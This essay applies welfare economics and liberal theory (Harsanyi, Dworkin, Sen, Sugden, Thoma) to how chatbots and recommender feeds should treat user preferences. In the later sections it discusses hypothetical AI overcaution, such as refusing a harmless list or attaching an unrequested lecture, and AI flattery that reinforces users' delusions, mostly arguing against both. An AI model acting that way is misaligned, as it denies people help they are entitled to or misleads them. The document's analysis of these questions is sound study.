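Economists also use Pareto's idea to defend markets. A standard theorem shows that under certain conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. But Qizilbash (2018), in *The market, utilitarianism and the corruption argument*, points out that if "better off" means getting what one would want with good information, the market may be inefficient when people buy in ignorance. Even someone who respects consumers' preferences then has a reason to support government intervention.

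Almost every real policy hurts somebody, so the Pareto principle rarely settles anything by itself. Economists who want to go further usually adopt some form of welfarism, which ranks outcomes only by how well off each person is. Utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare, are welfarists, and so are people who give extra weight to the worst off. In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, the legal economists Kaplow and Shavell (2003) defend a very inclusive version of welfarism. They count whatever matters to a person, including her feelings for others and any taste for seeing criminals punished, because they don't think an analyst should decide what other people ought to value.

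### A sum that favours cruelty

Suppose a video humiliates a woman and costs her 500 units of welfare. Each viewer who enjoys seeing her humiliated gains 0.01. If $n$ such people watch it, the change in total welfare is

$$\Delta W = 0.01n - 500$$

The sum is zero at 50,000 viewers and +500 at 100,000, so a utilitarian who counts every preference has to conclude that showing the video to 100,000 people made things better.

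R. M. Hare, a utilitarian philosopher, thought critics used such cases as a trick. He accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had so strong a desire. He held that ordinary moral intuitions suit ordinary life and prove little about cases that never arise. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the law professor Howard Chang answers that nobody in the example needs an especially strong desire, because the small pleasures of enough people can together outweigh the suffering. This reply is even stronger for a video feed, where it is common for one victim to have 100,000 spectators.

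Giving cruel pleasures less weight doesn't help much. If each viewer's pleasure counts for only 1% of its strength, the break-even point rises from 50,000 viewers to 5 million. Chang concludes that a satisfactory theory must exclude such pleasures altogether, since with any positive weight, a large enough audience would justify the harm.

Amartya Sen objected to welfarism more generally. Imagine a poor man with a welfare of 4 and a rich man with a welfare of 10. In one future, a tax on the rich man brings both of them to 8. In another, the government lets the poor man torture the rich man for pleasure, which also leaves both at 8. A welfarist has to rank these futures equally because she considers only welfare levels, and those are the same in both. Sen thought this showed that she was using too little information.

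### Harsanyi's exclusion of hostile preferences

Harsanyi was a utilitarian, and in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" he endorsed a principle of preference autonomy: the ultimate test of what is good for a person is what that person wants. He nevertheless excluded some preferences from the social total, naming "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". If economists follow him, the video's effect is −500 however many people enjoy it. (In AI research, Stuart Russell has since taken up Harsanyi's treatment of sadism and envy.)

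In a passage Chang quotes, Harsanyi argues that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards one person, however strong, can't oblige anyone to help him hurt someone else out of malice. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has "no claim for a hearing".

This exclusion is narrow. Harsanyi doesn't deny that the sadist enjoys himself, and the sadist's wish for a good dinner counts as much as anyone's. For the employee who wants revenge, his pleasure in his colleague's downfall would be left out of the sum, but his wish to be recognised for his own work would still count, and a chatbot could help him with that.

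It is doubtful whether the exclusion follows from Harsanyi's utilitarianism. He had argued in 1953 that an impartial person should judge a society as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Apply that to the video, with 100,000 viewers and one victim. Her expected gain is

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 0.01 - 500}{100{,}001} \approx 0.005$$

This is tiny but positive, so she should prefer the society that shows the video. For this sort of reason, the philosopher Eric Rakowski objects that a utilitarian who drops preferences about other people has abandoned the idea that motivated utilitarianism. Chang agrees if that idea is the equal-chance argument, but he would start from equal concern and respect for everyone instead.

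Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill does better, but it doesn't by itself exclude the viewers' pleasures. Someone who felt goodwill towards everybody might be slightly glad that each viewer was enjoying himself and much sorrier for the woman. That would be a reason to weigh the pleasures against her suffering, and with enough viewers the pleasures would again outweigh it. To exclude them, this person has to withhold goodwill from any pleasure in someone else's harm. That is reasonable, but it requires a judgment about what the pleasure is in. So Harsanyi seems to have added a substantive assessment of preferences to his utilitarianism, limited to what people may ask of one another.

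### Laundering preferences

In *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, the political theorist Robert Goodin (1995) argues that it is premature to respond to Sen's example by giving up on utility and protecting the victim with rights. He thinks economists feel forced to do this only because they usually treat a preference as a bare ranking and never ask what lies behind it. In his view, they should first see whether they can launder the objectionable preferences. As Chang describes it, Goodin proposes "input filters", which remove certain kinds of preference before anyone adds up the rest.

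Goodin has two ways to justify filtering preferences without simply overruling people. The first appeals to the person's own view. In *Harry Potter and the Welfare of the Willfully Blinded*, the economist Felix Bierbrauer explains that people's choices may reflect temptations or passing impulses that they wouldn't want a social judgment to count. The viewer at 1 a.m. might well say this about her clicks. An unrepentant sadist wouldn't say it about his preferences, so for him Goodin needs the second justification, which comes from the logic of the decision. People add up preferences because they think everyone's interests matter, and this reason already rules out some preferences.

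How much to remove is a harder question. Bierbrauer illustrates it with two characters from the Harry Potter novels, who are to share a cake. Harry is kind and takes pleasure in whatever Draco eats, while Draco envies whatever Harry eats. Suppose each boy's enjoyment of his own share is the square root of its size, Harry also gains a fifth of Draco's enjoyment, and Draco loses a fifth of Harry's. If $x$ is Harry's share, total welfare is

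$$W = 0.8\sqrt{x} + 1.2\sqrt{1-x}$$

| What the planner counts | Harry's share | Draco's share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 31% | 69% |
| Everything except envy | 41% | 59% |
| Only each boy's enjoyment of his own cake | 50% | 50% |

If the planner counts every preference, Draco gets more cake than Harry because Draco is envious and Harry is kind. Harsanyi's original exclusion removes the envy but leaves the kindness, so Harry still gets less. The planner can return to equal shares only by removing both. Bierbrauer stresses that this lowers total welfare as measured by all the preferences the boys actually have, which is 1.41 with equal shares and 1.44 with the lopsided ones.

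### Preferences about what others should have

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted the larger exclusion, which covers all external preferences. These concern what other people get, whereas a personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity. A white applicant to a segregated law school might favour segregation because it improves his own chances of a place, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one. Preferences based on affection can be external too, as when someone wants people like himself to do well.

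Dworkin argued that a utilitarian should ignore external preferences because counting them is double counting. If they count, a person's chances depend partly on how much other people like or respect her, on top of what they want for themselves. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them looks more like undercounting, since it reduces the influence of the people who hold them. Chang sides with Hart on this point, arguing that counting external preferences seems like double counting only to someone who has already decided they shouldn't count.

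Dworkin later argued that a utilitarian can't be neutral between political preferences that contradict her own theory and other preferences. A Nazi, for example, wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences fulfilled, while a utilitarian holds that everyone's preferences weigh the same. But she could think the Nazi's theory false, argue against it in public, and still count his disappointment as a loss. As Chang says, there's no contradiction in this. Her position is odd, though, because she has to keep track of how many people hold each political theory, and a false one gains weight in her decisions simply by becoming popular.

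Chang adopts Dworkin's distinction but defends it differently and excludes less. He thinks an observer committed to equal concern for everyone would give no weight to interests that rest on unequal concern, whether from hatred or favouritism. But Dworkin would also have excluded preferences about one's own life if they had moral or political roots. A woman might recycle because she thinks she owes it to others. If her satisfaction doesn't count, a planner should regard her recycling as wasted effort and try to reduce it, which is absurd. Chang therefore counts people's moral beliefs when they shape how those people want to live, but not when they are about how others should live.

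Kaplow and Shavell (2000) reply to Chang in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* by asking what counts as an external preference. If any preference regarding other people counts, then so do the wish to watch a football match or have company at dinner, and love for one's children. If only some of these should be excluded, they ask who would choose which ones, and by what criteria. They also suspect that Chang would have to count the preference of a sadist who simply likes watching people suffer after all, since the pleasure is the sadist's own. This seems uncharitable, because Chang explicitly lists sadism among the preferences to exclude, but he doesn't offer a definition that would exclude it.

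They add that excluding a preference can backfire. If a planner ignores the sadist's main source of pleasure, the sadist will look worse off than he is. A planner who favours the badly off might then give him more money, and he might spend it on sadism.

Kaplow and Shavell think most people's aversion to counting sadistic preferences has a welfarist explanation. Teaching children to be disgusted by cruelty makes them less likely to be cruel, so the disgust is useful even if it is a poor guide to which preferences should count. That may explain the intuition, but it doesn't help with the humiliating video, where the cruelty has already happened and the audience's enjoyment still outweighs the harm to the victim.

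### Lewd and Prude

Sen's best-known example involves no cruelty. Two people, Lewd and Prude, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd would like to read it, and Prude would not. But Prude is even more upset by the thought of Lewd enjoying it, while Lewd would get even more fun from imagining Prude's embarrassment than from reading it himself. The example needs only their rankings, but some made-up numbers show what the external preferences do:

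| | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude, all preferences | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Lewd, all preferences | +5 | +2 | 0 |
| Total, all preferences | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Total, personal preferences only | −2 | +2 | 0 |

If every preference counts, including those about what other people read, the best outcome is for the person who hates such books to read this one. If only people's preferences about their own reading count, Lewd should read it, as a liberal would expect.

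In Sen's example, liberty seems to require that Prude and Lewd each decide whether he himself reads a book. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Prude would rather have nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle requires society to rank it higher too. This makes the ranking circular, so no outcome is best. Sen concluded, without adding anything up, that the Pareto principle can't hold universally.

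The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights. Lewd could promise not to read the book if Prude promised to read it, and a liberal has no obvious reason to forbid this contract. Sen answered that the contract would be hard to enforce, and that either man might refuse to sign because he believes people should mind their own business. Chang replies that the enforcement problem is practical and doesn't show the trade would be bad. If one of them refuses on principle, he no longer prefers the trade all things considered, so there is no unanimous preference to override. Bierbrauer imagines a liberal prude who admits that Lewd's reading annoys him but wouldn't want his annoyance used to stop it.

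Lewd accepting Prude's offer is very different from a library withdrawing the book because Prude is upset. A platform blurs that difference if it counts one user's disapproval when deciding what another user can see. Complaints are a proper reason to act when they are evidence that a post harms somebody, but a complaint that merely objects to what a stranger enjoys reading expresses an external preference, like Prude's.

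Chang builds Gibbard's idea into his theory by giving the Pareto principle priority, so that external preferences are excluded only when people disagree. Kaplow and Shavell argue that this leaves fairness with almost no weight. If everyone is a penny better off under one set of laws than under a much fairer set, everyone prefers the less fair laws, so Chang's rule requires choosing them, however unfair they are. This is less damaging to the exclusion of hostile preferences than it looks, because the humiliated woman wouldn't accept the video for a penny, and without her there's no unanimity. Kaplow and Shavell's other objection seems more serious. Under Chang's procedure, society may rank A above B when these are the only options but B above A once a third option is available, even if nobody would choose the third.

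### Wants that concern only the chooser

None of these exclusions applies to the viewer at 1 a.m., because her preference is about her own evening. An economist who thinks she should stop watching needs a different reason to discount her choice.

Richard Musgrave introduced the idea of merit goods in the 1950s and developed it in *The Theory of Public Finance* (1959). These are goods that a government considers so worthwhile that it provides more of them than consumers would buy for themselves. His examples included school lunches, subsidised housing and free education, and he treated heavy taxes on alcohol as the reverse case. A government that only wanted to satisfy parents' preferences could give them money to spend on lunches or something else. Providing the lunches instead shows that it cares what they get.

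Some apparent merit goods have ordinary justifications. Education, for instance, benefits people other than the pupil, and a child isn't a sovereign consumer. The remaining cases rest openly on judgments about what is worthwhile. In a 1987 dictionary article, Musgrave suggested that the concept applies best to values a community holds in common, such as looking after historic sites or supporting learning and the arts. A feed would be treating lectures as a merit good if it ranked them higher than a viewer's own tastes would justify, simply because lectures are worthwhile. This would be harder to excuse in a feed than in a parliament, because voters can at least remove a parliament.

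Most economists since then have appealed to the chooser's own standards. Harsanyi wanted policy to follow people's informed preferences, and his test case was a drug addict. If an addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he is serious by seeking medical help, Harsanyi takes quitting to be his real preference even if he keeps using the drug. If he decides after equally careful reflection to continue, Harsanyi accepts that too.

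It is hard to tax tempting goods in a way that helps one group without harming another. Bierbrauer describes a 2006 analysis by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin of smokers with differing amounts of self-control. A cigarette tax can benefit all of them, because it helps heavy smokers cut down and the government can use the revenue to compensate light smokers. But this works only if heavy smoking always indicates a self-control problem. If some heavy smokers know the risks and are content with their choice, the tax makes them worse off. An automatic cut-off at 1 a.m. has the same defect, because some of the people still watching have just come home from a late shift.

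Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they describe each choice by the options available and the conditions under which the person chose, such as the time of day or the default option. An option $x$ is better for her than $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if, under all the conditions that count, she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If her choice changes with those conditions, the method leaves the two options unranked.

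Under Bernheim and Rangel's method, an analyst may disregard a choice only with evidence that the person processed the facts incorrectly. Their example is an American in London who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right. Nobody infers that he wanted to be hit by a car. Suppose a viewer decides at nine every evening to stop watching at midnight, but is still watching at one. Unless there is a reason to disregard one set of choices, the method can't be used to determine which is better for her. She knows what time it is, and being tired isn't obviously like looking the wrong way. Many people will find this frustrating, but it stops an economist from dismissing her late-night choices merely because he disapproves of them.

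Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein were more willing to act. In *Nudge* (2008), they recommend changing how options are presented, for instance by putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, without removing any option or making it much more expensive. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard rules out merit goods that the person doesn't care about, and it plainly covers a map for someone who is lost. In a 2018 article, Sunstein admitted that it doesn't always give an answer. It works when people already have a clear preference, and often when they have a self-control problem they recognise. But sometimes a person would be content with either result, or the nudge itself shapes what she later thinks of it. (The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have settled judgments of the kind the standard needs.)

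The viewer might belong to any of these groups. If she has told the service she wants to stop at midnight, a reminder helps her by her own standard. If she would be equally happy tomorrow to have slept or to have watched more episodes, the "as judged by themselves" standard leaves the decision to whoever designed the reminder.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

All these proposals try to repair the link between preference and welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that satisfying preferences is the same thing as welfare. People's preferences are not always about their own interests, and even when they are, false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman and McPherson hold that economists can still use preferences as *evidence* of welfare, provided that people are trying to benefit themselves and are reasonably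 good judges of how to do it.

The evidential view answers David Enoch's complaint about correcting desires, because it treats a preference as evidence about a person's welfare, and that evidence can be wrong. It also handles Parfit's case of the stranger on the train. Parfit's desire for the stranger to recover is not evidence about his own welfare, because he wanted it for the stranger's sake.

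How far a choice should move an observer depends on how often choices of that kind are right. Suppose a video service starts with no idea whether another hour of watching or going to bed is better for the viewer, and she chooses to watch. If people's choices in such conditions are right 80% of the time, the probability that watching is better for her is 0.80. If late-night choices are right only 55% of the time, it is 0.55. Now suppose that a survey, which is right 70% of the time and errs independently of the choices, points towards bed. The odds that watching was better become

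$$\frac{0.55}{0.45} \times \frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 0.52$$

which is a probability of about 0.34, so the service should now believe the survey. With choices that are right 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.63, and it should still believe the choice.

But it is unclear how anyone would arrive at the 80% and the 55%. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that nobody has yet shown preferences to be reliable evidence of welfare, or even the best evidence there is. Checking whether choices track welfare requires some independent idea of how well people's lives are going, and that seems to bring back the philosophical dispute that economists hoped to avoid.

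The evidential view appealed to economists partly because it would let them avoid deciding what well-being is. Hersch (2015) explains in *Can an Evidential Account Justify Relying on Preferences for Well-Being Policy?* that policymakers may want to use preferences while remaining agnostic about what well-being is, and that Hausman claims they can, whatever theory of welfare is correct. This is plausible where the theories agree. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists can all treat someone's choice of clean water over dirty water as good evidence of her welfare. They may not agree about the retired man's list of lamp posts. His choice is excellent evidence that the list will satisfy him, but an objective list theorist could accept that and still ask whether it is good for him.

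Sarch's objection shows that the evidential view is incomplete, but it isn't a reason to replace people's choices with an analyst's opinion, which also needs checking. A company that runs a recommender system has an additional reason to distrust its own opinion, because it earns money when people keep watching.

On this view, a system that has to act on poor evidence should mostly try to get better evidence before overriding anyone. A chatbot can tell the founder about her losses and see whether she still wants praise. A feed can ask its viewer at nine in the evening when she would like to stop, and give her answer more weight than another click at one in the morning. The employee's request is weak evidence even about his own welfare, because he is trying to affect somebody else's, and it is no evidence that his colleague would accept the plan. The retired man knows his own interests far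 better than a chatbot does, which is a good reason to help him with the list.

The evidential view also gives a reason, separate from autonomy, to be wary of steering. If the company quietly fills the feed with dull videos after midnight and the viewer goes to bed, it learns very little about whether she wanted to stop. It would learn more from her response to a reminder she was free to ignore.

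## The case for leaving wants unexamined

Even a company with excellent evidence about its users' welfare might do better to leave their wants unexamined. Someone can hold this view without believing that satisfying a preference is always good for the person who has it. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that an economist may admit that people are sometimes wrong about their own good and still defer to them, because she values their autonomy or doubts that she knows better. On this "anti-paternalist" ideal, the only reason to override a person's view of her own interests is to protect someone else's interests. The argument therefore doesn't cover the employee's revenge, which would hurt his colleague. The cases that test it are the founder, the viewer and the retired man.

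### People usually know their own circumstances best

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument from knowledge in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought even ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders must rely on general presumptions about what is good for people. Some of these are false, and even a true one may not fit a particular person. Mill concluded that when the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

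A chatbot might have evidence that retired people are happier on average if they join a club, but that doesn't mean this man would enjoy a club more than a day of walking and counting. He also has more reason than the chatbot to get the answer right. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training language models from written principles, includes the principle that users should decide about their own lives because they, not the model, must live with the consequences.

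But Mill was thinking of neighbours and magistrates, and a video service has much more information about a person than they did. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from unstructured records of what they do and proposes actions to suit them. A service with two years of data on the viewer's late nights, and her survey answers from the mornings after, might predict her regret better than she can at 1 a.m.

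Suppose that 30% of the people still watching at 1 a.m. would regret another hour, and that the service correctly classifies 80% of those who would regret it and 80% of those who wouldn't. Out of 1,000 viewers, it flags 240 who would regret watching and 140 who wouldn't. If it stops the feed for everyone it flags, it is wrong about 37% of them, so Mill's worry about interfering in the wrong place still applies even when prediction is fairly good. If it tells them what it expects and leaves the feed running, the 140 lose a few seconds, and each viewer can combine the prediction with what she knows about tomorrow. *SIGMA* follows the same order, making the risks clear and then respecting the choice.

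### The insult in overruling people

If a waiter refuses to bring a customer a third glass of wine for her own good, she may resent it even if she had already decided to stop. The waiter is right about the wine, so Mill's argument from knowledge doesn't explain her resentment. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), the philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that paternalism is wrong largely because the paternalist acts on a low opinion of someone's ability to run her own life.

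Many liberal philosophers similarly hold that a state should be neutral between ideas of the good life, because it has to justify its laws to citizens who disagree about how to live. It can build roads that people use to get to the opera and to darts matches, but it shouldn't close darts halls on the ground that opera is nobler. A developer that adopted this principle would have its chatbot help as readily with lamp posts as with mathematics.

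How neutral anyone can be depends on the kind of neutrality. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and argued that no one can have all three. A chatbot could be neutral in aim if its developer didn't intend it to favour any pastime, but it wouldn't be neutral in effect, because it can format a list of lamp posts in seconds and can't help anyone throw a dart. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought neutrality could be a matter of degree, and *Embracing Contradiction* describes an attempt by Fisher and colleagues to apply this idea to politics. They proposed eight techniques, including refusing to answer and presenting several reasonable views, and evaluated nine language models on 7,314 political queries. Greater neutrality came with measurable trade-offs, for instance in usefulness.

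Neutrality of justification seems the most relevant kind here. A rule is neutral in this sense if its defence doesn't depend on one conception of the good life being better than another. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) concedes that this may be achievable for people who accept that it rests on particular values, such as tolerance. So a developer who has its chatbot help with the lamp posts relies on the value that people should run their own lives, but doesn't need an opinion about lamp posts.

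The argument from respect is much weaker as a reason for saying nothing. Liberals want the state to be neutral in large part because it can fine or imprison people. Nobody expects neutrality from a friend, and a friend who praised the founder's plan just to spare her feelings would be treating her as someone who can't bear bad news. Respecting her judgment means giving her the figures. But this doesn't justify refusing to help her. If a chatbot declined to format the retired man's list because he ought to find something better to do, its developer would be in the same position as the waiter.

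### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Designers who want a system to look past people's choices often say that it will serve what people *really* want. Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have preferred if nothing had distorted her reasoning. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that there is always a true preference to reconstruct.

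One of their examples is a 1990 experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students chose between the mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among choosers and $7.12 among sellers. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

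In a second example, from 1998, Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something like a Mars bar over an apple, whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive. As in the first example, the choices conflict and it is unclear which one is the error.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification makes sense only if each of us contains an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. They see no good psychological basis for this picture. When people are hungrier, they pay more attention to whether food will fill them up and less to its other qualities. The same psychology explains what they choose in either state, so there's no reason to credit one of the choices to the true self.

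In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden adds that better reasoning wouldn't remove the conflict. Thoma explains that Sugden imagines a "SuperReasoner" who is perfectly rational, strong-willed and well informed. She would still have feelings like hunger, which would draw her attention to different things at different times.

A viewer may plan at nine to stop watching at midnight, then keep watching. A developer may call the plan her real preference, but on Sugden's view she is attending to different things at different hours. A developer who favors the plan is adding its own opinion that sleep matters more.

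Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are plain mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, customers often pay more than they need to, and it's reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. We can rank the tariffs by price whatever the customer thinks of them, but we have no comparable way to rank an apple against a Mars bar. The founder's case is closer to the tariffs, because arithmetic shows a loss on every sale.

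#### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden proposes that economists stop ranking outcomes by people's preferences and rank sets of options instead. Under his opportunity criterion, if a person can choose from set $B$, and $B$ contains everything in set $A$ and something more, she is better off with $B$:

$$A \subsetneq B \;\Rightarrow\; B \text{ is better for her than } A$$

Sugden addresses his advice to citizens, not to a planner who acts for them. He thinks each of them can see that having more options is in her interest, whatever she comes to want and even if she would choose differently tomorrow. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes the larger aim as replacing utilitarianism with contractarianism as the basis of economics.

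By the opportunity criterion, an automatic cut-off at 1 a.m. makes the viewer worse off, and a shelf of lectures she can ignore makes her better off. But the criterion can't be used to judge ranking, because putting a different video first leaves every video available. It also doesn't clearly settle whether she is better off with a lock that she can set at 9 p.m. and can't undo at 1 a.m., since the lock gives her an extra option in the evening and takes others away later. So the criterion is a good defence against a company that removes options, but it doesn't help with most of a feed's work, which is deciding what to show first.

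#### Thoma's assessment

Thoma agrees that hidden preferences are a problem. If they are supposed to be actual states of mind, it's implausible that everyone who chooses inconsistently has a consistent set of them. If they are only what a person would prefer under better conditions, they may have little to do with that person. Thoma imagines that if she knew all publicly available information, she would lose any desire to read and learn. We can't infer from this whether reading is in her interest now, when she lacks that information.

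Her solution starts from what she calls direct desires, which are more basic than preferences. These are desires about the features of things, such as taste, healthiness and cost. People construct a preference between two snacks only when they have to choose. A choice can then be a mistake by the person's own standard, even if they have no hidden ranking of the snacks. If someone wants to avoid peanuts but misreads a label, their choice doesn't serve their desires. If they make no such error and still choose differently at different times of day, their desires are probably too imprecise to settle which snack is better for them.

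Thoma argues that on this reading, Bernheim and Rangel's method survives Sugden's criticism because it leaves options unranked when choices between them vary with the conditions. She also takes up a test for mistakes that Bernheim published in 2016. Under this test, a choice is a mistake only if the person's picture of the options conflicted with information she had, and she would have chosen differently without that conflict. The founder's request for praise could count as a mistake if the losses appear in her own accounts.

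Thoma thinks an anti-paternalist welfare economics is possible and that Sugden's critique is not enough reason to give up ranking outcomes. Her approach permits what she calls means paternalism, which corrects people about how to reach their ends but leaves the ends alone. She leaves open the worry that if we defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, we should also defer to them when they are wrong about how to get what they want.

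Content neutrality also has a problem if the viewer has no settled preference about the next hour, because a neutral system then has nothing definite to serve.

### One company's view of the good, applied to everybody

Suppose a thousand advisers each have an independent 10% chance of holding some harmful view about retirement. About a hundred of them will hold it, and their clients can find out that other advisers disagree. If a single adviser serves everyone instead, the expected number of badly advised people is the same, but there is a 10% chance that everyone gets the bad advice and has no other advice to compare it with.

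Chatbots are much closer to the second arrangement. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) say that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, and warn that systems built on a single moral doctrine would reproduce "cultural hegemony at scale". Their warning is more telling because they want AI systems to promote human flourishing and several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

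OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Tucker Carlson in an interview that the company had consulted hundreds of experts on how ChatGPT should behave, but that the final decision rested with the company and, publicly, with him. Infobae's *Sam Altman confiesa su mayor temor con ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the interview.

In October 2025 Altman himself made a version of the power argument. He announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* quotes the principle behind the change as "treat adult users like adults". After critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he compared the policy to age limits on R-rated films.

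Altman's position was narrower than full content neutrality. He excluded anything that harms other people, and said that OpenAI would treat users in a mental-health crisis very differently. He also promised, in a passage that Futurism quotes, to help users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". To keep that promise to the viewer, a company would have to decide whether going to bed on time is really one of her goals or just something she says. But Altman came closest to neutrality on wants that are harmless and merely unworthy, for which he made no exception.

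OpenAI didn't release the feature in December. It delayed the release twice, then shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), following the Financial Times, attributes the decision to pushback from staff, investors and advisors. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that there was still no launch date.

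Elsewhere OpenAI has become stricter. It has estimated users' ages from their behaviour since January 2026, and in August it made a more restrictive version of ChatGPT the default for anyone it takes to be under 18. SMARTmania's *ChatGPT for Teens je chatbot pro nezletilé* notes that some adults have complained of being put in the teenage version, which they can leave only by verifying their age. In November, Chip.pl's *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (2026) reported new limits on questions about weapons and mass attacks. These measures mostly protect children and third parties, so they fit Altman's exceptions. The decision to shelve adult mode fits them less well, although a worry about emotional attachment concerns the product's effect on people and needn't involve any view about the worth of erotica.

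The same episode exposes a weakness in the power argument. OpenAI announced the permission and then withdrew it, and its users had no vote on either decision. The company's power comes from how many people use its product, and it keeps that power whether or not it has opinions about their wants. Deferring to users can also be very profitable. In a podcast in August 2025, Altman said OpenAI could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but be badly misaligned with its long-term goal. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company, alleging among other things that ChatGPT's agreeable design reinforces users' delusions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Whether or not a court accepts that allegation, a company can do harm on a very large scale by giving people what they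 ask for.

Laukkonen and colleagues would rather distribute the power. They distinguish guidance that a user has authorised, to help her act on her own higher goals, from goals that somebody else sets for her. Users could choose a system that simply follows instructions or one that challenges them. This seems a better answer to concentrated power than indifference, but a company would still have to decide the default for users who never choose.

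### Every design has defaults

Sunstein and Thaler think this problem defeats anti-paternalism altogether. In a 2003 paper that Infante and colleagues discuss, they point out that the director of a cafeteria has to put some food at the front, where more people will take it. She could arrange the food to make customers as well off as possible, in her judgment, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Anti-paternalists prefer the second policy. But if the customers' choices depend on the arrangement, there is no such thing as what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that anti-paternalism is "incoherent" and that a well-meaning director can reasonably follow only the first policy.

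They are right that the director can't avoid having an influence. The same is true of a feed, since even a newest-first ranking favours people who post often. But the director doesn't have to arrange the food by her own view of what is good for people. She could rotate the dishes each week, put the cheapest first, or ask customers at the door what they would like to see. Each of these policies changes what people eat, but she can defend all of them without judging which foods are good for people. In Rawls's terms, the policies are neutral in aim but not in effect.

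Sunstein and Thaler could answer that this is perverse if she knows that putting fruit at the front would prevent some heart attacks without making anyone worse off. That's a strong point, but only because nearly everyone wants to avoid heart attacks. The director is relying on something her customers already want, so the example doesn't support substantive assessment. The later standard in *Nudge*, "as judged by themselves", doesn't justify going beyond what they want either. It also fits poorly with the cafeteria argument, because if customers have no firm preferences until she arranges the counter, it's hard to see which of their judgments she should consult. She may fall back on her own idea of good eating, but having to put *something* at the front is no evidence that her idea is correct.

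The argument also applies only where influence is unavoidable, as it is in ordering and presentation. The director has to choose what goes at eye level, but she doesn't have to lock the cake away. A chatbot's developer has to choose a default tone and length for its answers, but can still have it compile the lamp-post list. Refusals and cut-offs are usually optional, so they need a separate defence.

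### Judging a want without overruling it

Mill wrote that if a man is harming only himself, others may reason with him, try to persuade him and even plead with him, but they may not force him. He gave the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there's no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him cross.

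Most arguments for content neutrality are likewise arguments against overriding what people want. The 140 viewers the service flags by mistake lose their evening's viewing only if it stops the feed, and the customer resents the waiter for refusing to bring the wine. Hearing an opinion doesn't take away any options, so it isn't a loss by Sugden's criterion.

Judging a user's preferences raises separate objections, even if the system then does exactly as the user asked. On Quong's account, the low opinion of a person is itself part of the insult, and the retired man who asked for help with lamp posts could reasonably be annoyed to receive his list with a paragraph about loneliness attached. To work out what the list is for, the system also has to find out about him. *Behavior Latticing* warns that such inferences could be used for surveillance, and that people may dislike how much a system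 can tell about them, especially when its insights are critical.

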